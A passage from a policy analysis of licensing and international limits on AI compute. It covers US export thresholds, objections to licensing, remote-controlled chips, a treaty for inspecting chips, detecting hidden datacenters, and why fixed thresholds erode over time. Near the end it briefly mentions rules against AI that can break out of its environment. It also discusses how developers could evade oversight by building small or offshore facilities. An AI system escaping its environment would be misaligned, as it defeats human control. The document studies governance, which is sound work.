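The two export rules have by far the lowest thresholds, and both fall within the range that ControlAI wants to license, from 100 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. American officials were evidently willing to require permission for quite small amounts of compute when they were worried about China. Warner's bill would cover almost none of ControlAI's range.

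### Competition and investment

Many opponents of licensing believe it would protect the companies that already dominate AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, argued later that year that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. On this view, established companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, so a licence mostly keeps out their rivals.

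When the threshold is high, the cost of paperwork is a weak basis for this objection. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies is about 330 hours each, which is trivial for a company that owns $3.5 billion worth of chips. Delay would cost far more. If those chips stay useful for four years, each month they sit idle wastes about $73 million. Established companies could keep earning money from their existing sites while they waited, but a new company might have no other income.

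Supporters could reduce this burden by letting companies apply before construction and by giving the agency a deadline, as the 2024 bill did for its reviews of models. They can also point out that a start-up renting chips would not need a datacenter licence. But the start-up would then depend on the few companies that had one. The 2024 bill included a statement of Congress's opinion that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but this statement would not have bound the office.

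The other economic objection is that companies would build elsewhere. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule when BIS announced it, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, companies with datacenter projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied against the rule, because it limited how much compute they could install there and how they could use it. A domestic licence could instead make those countries more attractive.

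An American developer could escape a licence fairly easily by moving to Malaysia, despite the chip export controls that supporters can cite as a safeguard. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The Diffusion Rule was a stronger safeguard because it made American companies with a universal authorisation keep half their computing power at home. To prevent such moves, Congress would have to attach the same conditions to exported chips as to chips at home, and it would face the same lobbying that helped to defeat the Diffusion Rule.

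### "Right to compute" laws

Some opponents see computing as a matter of individual rights. Montana passed the first state "right to compute" law in April 2025. It treats owning and using computing equipment for lawful purposes as part of the rights to property and free expression. State or local restrictions that infringe those rights must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, offers a version to other states.

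Its defenders see little difference between licensing a computer and licensing a printing press. They also worry that a threshold meant for a few giant sites could fall until it covered ordinary businesses. That concern is reasonable for a scheme like ControlAI's, whose threshold would start at about 100 H100s and might have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

Supporters of licensing can answer that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, and that a rule for the very largest datacenters is narrow. A Montana court might accept that argument for a threshold of 100,000 chips but not for one of 100. Montana's law could not block a federal licensing requirement, since a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Its main effect would be on states that might otherwise have tried licensing before the federal government did.

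### What existing law allows

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded in its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that existing federal powers could support parts of a licensing system for AI hardware and models, but that a comprehensive system would almost certainly require new legislation.

The Defense Production Act is the most useful of these powers. One section lets the president demand information from companies, and Executive Order 14110 used that section to impose its reporting duties. Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found these arguments legally dubious, but thought an indefinite reporting duty was unusual because earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time. A new president could probably revive the reporting duty without a new statute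 if the Act is in force. The last renewal that LawAI describes ran only until September 2025.

Another part of the Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met their safety conditions, which would work as a partial licence. LawAI said this use of the power would be more aggressive than any before and thought it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to restrict an industry.

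Courts would probably be sceptical too. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A rule that could close datacenters worth tens of billions of dollars would be an obvious candidate for that test, and the Korean War-era law behind it does not mention datacenters.

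Export law gives the government clearer authority to refuse permission, but a company that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia does not export them. The government could attach conditions to its own grants and contracts, although a company could avoid these by turning down the money. The think tank IFP has asked the federal energy regulator to combine faster grid connections for AI datacenters with security standards (IFP, 2026). That might persuade operators to improve their security, but an operator whose site has its own power plant would have less need to agree.

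Congress could almost certainly create a facility licence under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill on datacenters that use at least 20 MW, includes a finding that datacenters and their power sources substantially affect that commerce. A licensing statute could rest on the same finding, but it would have to specify what an operator must prove to get a licence and when the agency may refuse one.

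## Stricter international limits and the detection of unlicensed datacenters

An American licence would not stop a developer from building in another country. Two proposals from 2025 would set worldwide limits and control hardware more closely than a licence does. One would control it through the chips themselves, and the other would keep inspectors beside the chips.

### Chips that need permission to run

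In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, as ControlAI does, and to ban running any AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. The speed limit applies to each AI system, so a datacenter with a million H100-equivalents could presumably run ten separate systems at the limit.

The plan starts with the American government asking companies to pause any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would have to add controls to their chips. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate to create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Chip owners would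 report their computation to the agency, and later the hardware would report it directly. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

Aguirre's licences depend on what a model can do. A developer would have to register a model before training if it was strong in two of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If it was strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan first.

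Any datacenter cluster with fast internal links that is capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would need regular authorisation from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre explains that each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. The governor could authorise a fixed amount of computation, after which the chips would stop until it authorised more. It could also limit the size of a cluster by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to.

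The governor could check a chip's location by timing its signed reply to a request. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 300 km away.

With small enough allowances, this would work like a datacenter licence that expired every few days, and the governor could end it without sending anyone to the site. The plan depends heavily on that power because its speed limit provides little breakout time. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s could complete a prohibited run in under four months, compared with 3.2 years at ControlAI's ceiling.

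Aguirre believes that current chips have the features needed for a first version, and points out that phone makers already lock stolen phones remotely. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that full controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to get into enough chips. Location checks would be much easier. The same paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to time chips' replies would cost less than $1 million over several years. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, current chips are probably not secure enough for their reported locations to be reliable.

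### Custody instead of a licence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI that would not rely on remote controls. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Miotti proposed in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would check the code and allow only techniques on an approved list.

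For hardware, the treaty would require continuous supervision instead of permission. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold by calculating breakout time. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

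Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would then submit a list of the chips every 90 days, with locations and, where available, serial numbers. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacenter, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inside the datacenter, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show how operators were using the chips. If that evidence was not good enough, operators would have to switch the chips off.

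Private companies could still own the hardware. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger datacenter and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

A licence would give much weaker assurance between rival states, because the operator works unsupervised between inspections and the regulator belongs to the government that other countries suspect of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would reassure neither. They also argue that inspectors cannot verify how chips are used without knowing where they are. Supervising only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unsupervised chips, not on their shrinking share of the world's stock.

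Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, risk exposing sensitive information, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. In practice, supervision would work only for chips that the authorities have found. Scher and colleagues think datacenters with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, though their own threshold is 16.

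### Three enforcement problems

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examine how enforcement changes as the facility needed to break an agreement gets smaller. They divide it into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, which means stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored facilities
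- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding facilities that nobody has declared

They conclude that as limits get stricter, detection of unlicensed datacenters fails before the other controls do. Inspectors in a monitored facility can check each chip, and can cut the power if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. Chip trackers can follow each new chip, and if that fails, governments can halt production, because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Governments have no similar fallback for a facility whose location is unknown. Smaller facilities are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check.

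This ranking is convincing as engineering, but it includes some drastic measures as solutions. Closing a datacenter or halting the world's production of AI chips would stop violations, but few governments would do either lightly. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which they say may matter before the technical limits do. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

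If governments could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement began, rather than indefinitely.

Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Their comparison lists no detection measures for Aguirre's plan. Detection would matter less if every chip needed a governor's permission to run, but millions of existing chips can run without it.

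### What satellites and sales records reveal

The main evidence on satellite detection comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise datacenters in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier detected every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW and included a small university cluster.

Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling equipment normally found on much larger ones. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of those above that size. Smaller datacenters can use more common equipment:

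| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. Smaller sites might be found with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

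Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a datacenter contains AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They can give inspectors a list of places to visit, which is manageable if it covers only large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 MW worldwide, although this is probably an undercount. For sites above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

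Public records provide another test of detection. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it reported having located facilities holding 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, and the world total was then roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By the end of March 2026, its coverage was 26% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Koopmanschap and Barten combine figures from different dates when they write that Epoch AI located 15% of 20.2 million chips, and they treat H100-equivalents as individual chips.

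Coverage has continued to grow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates it at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI has no power to demand documents, yet it roughly tripled its coverage in about a year. The original 15% therefore reflected how long Epoch AI had been looking more than how much compute was hidden. But it concentrates on the largest sites and warns that it could be missing many below 100 MW, which is ten times the power of a datacenter at ControlAI's ceiling.

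It is easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

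This bound is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents in one place could perform 10^27 FLOP in 12 days. The missing chips are almost certainly more scattered, but their true number could also be higher, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China. Deliberate concealment would make every method less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

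### Finding datacenters above ControlAI's thresholds

A datacenter at ControlAI's ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s needs about 10 MW, which is close to the limit of satellite detection. Regulators could therefore expect to find most facilities that are well above the ceiling, if their owners were not hiding them. Enforcement matters more for these facilities than for those near the ceiling, because larger facilities would have shorter breakout times.

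That advantage may not last, because even an unchanged ceiling could become harder to enforce as chips become more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues measured, a datacenter at the ceiling would need only about 2.3 MW after five years, and Clymer's classifier missed a facility larger than that.

Facilities at the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents, are already far too small for satellites to detect. Such a facility fits in a 12-metre container and uses about as much electricity as many ordinary businesses. A regulator would have to rely on operators to declare these facilities and use other records to find undeclared ones.

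Records from the largest cloud companies would cover most compute, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But these companies mostly run datacenters that are far too large for ControlAI's licence. The businesses and laboratories that would need a licence are more likely to be smaller owners, whose purchases are harder to trace.

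A national regulator would have legal powers that a foreign satellite operator lacks. Scher and colleagues suggest mandatory reporting, chip sales records and interviews with technicians who know how to build datacenters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds information from other suppliers, because datacenters need many specialised components besides chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list a registry of chip locations among ControlAI's measures, but not chip production tracking or whistleblower protection. Both would be sensible additions. Without production tracking, the regulator would struggle to tell which chips were missing from the registry.

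Missing a few facilities near the licensing threshold would not ruin the scheme today, because each is too slow to matter much by itself. Such facilities would become a danger if many were used together, or if algorithms made each one more capable.

### Why fixed thresholds weaken

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. ControlAI's ceiling is 100 times its licensing threshold. At that rate, in a little over four years, 100 H100s could do what 10,000 can do now. A facility that small is nearly impossible to find from above, but it would then be as dangerous as one at today's ceiling.

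If the same trend continued for the plan's full 20 years, it would reduce the computation required by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Progress may well slow long before then, but it can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

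Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would extend the rules to smaller facilities that are harder to find. Aguirre's international agency could lower them, and under the MIRI treaty the technical body's director could make urgent changes for 30 days unless the United States or China vetoed them. Scher and colleagues warn that if the computing power needed for dangerous AI kept falling for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers or should try.

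Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. ControlAI's hardware ceiling alone would probably not slow that research much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of what the ceiling would allow at one site.

Training across several sites also weakens a threshold set for each building. The MIRI treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, have links faster than 25 Gbit/s, or work together over a network. The last condition would cover distributed training even over slow connections, but to apply it, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Aguirre's lists of permitted connections, built into the chips, could enforce a similar limit once enough chips had them.

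A model can also become more capable after its initial training, through further training or by doing more computation before it answers. The MIRI treaty limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, and Aguirre's speed limit covers models in use. A facility ceiling like ControlAI's addresses these gains better than a limit on training runs, because it applies whatever the chips are used for. But it would not stop a company from running copies of a model at many permitted sites.

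The Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked Miotti whether heavier computation after training would invalidate compute limits. Miotti said it "challenges it, but it doesn't invalidate it". He argued that compute is only a proxy for an AI system's intelligence, though a very good one, and that regulators have to use it because nobody can yet measure intelligence directly. "A Narrow Path" therefore also has rules that do not depend on compute, such as the test against remote workers and bans on AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment.

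This is a good reason not to judge the whole plan by its numbers. But the extra rules would be hard to enforce in undeclared datacenters. A regulator can compare a model with remote workers only if it knows the model exists, and a developer training one there would have no reason to submit it.
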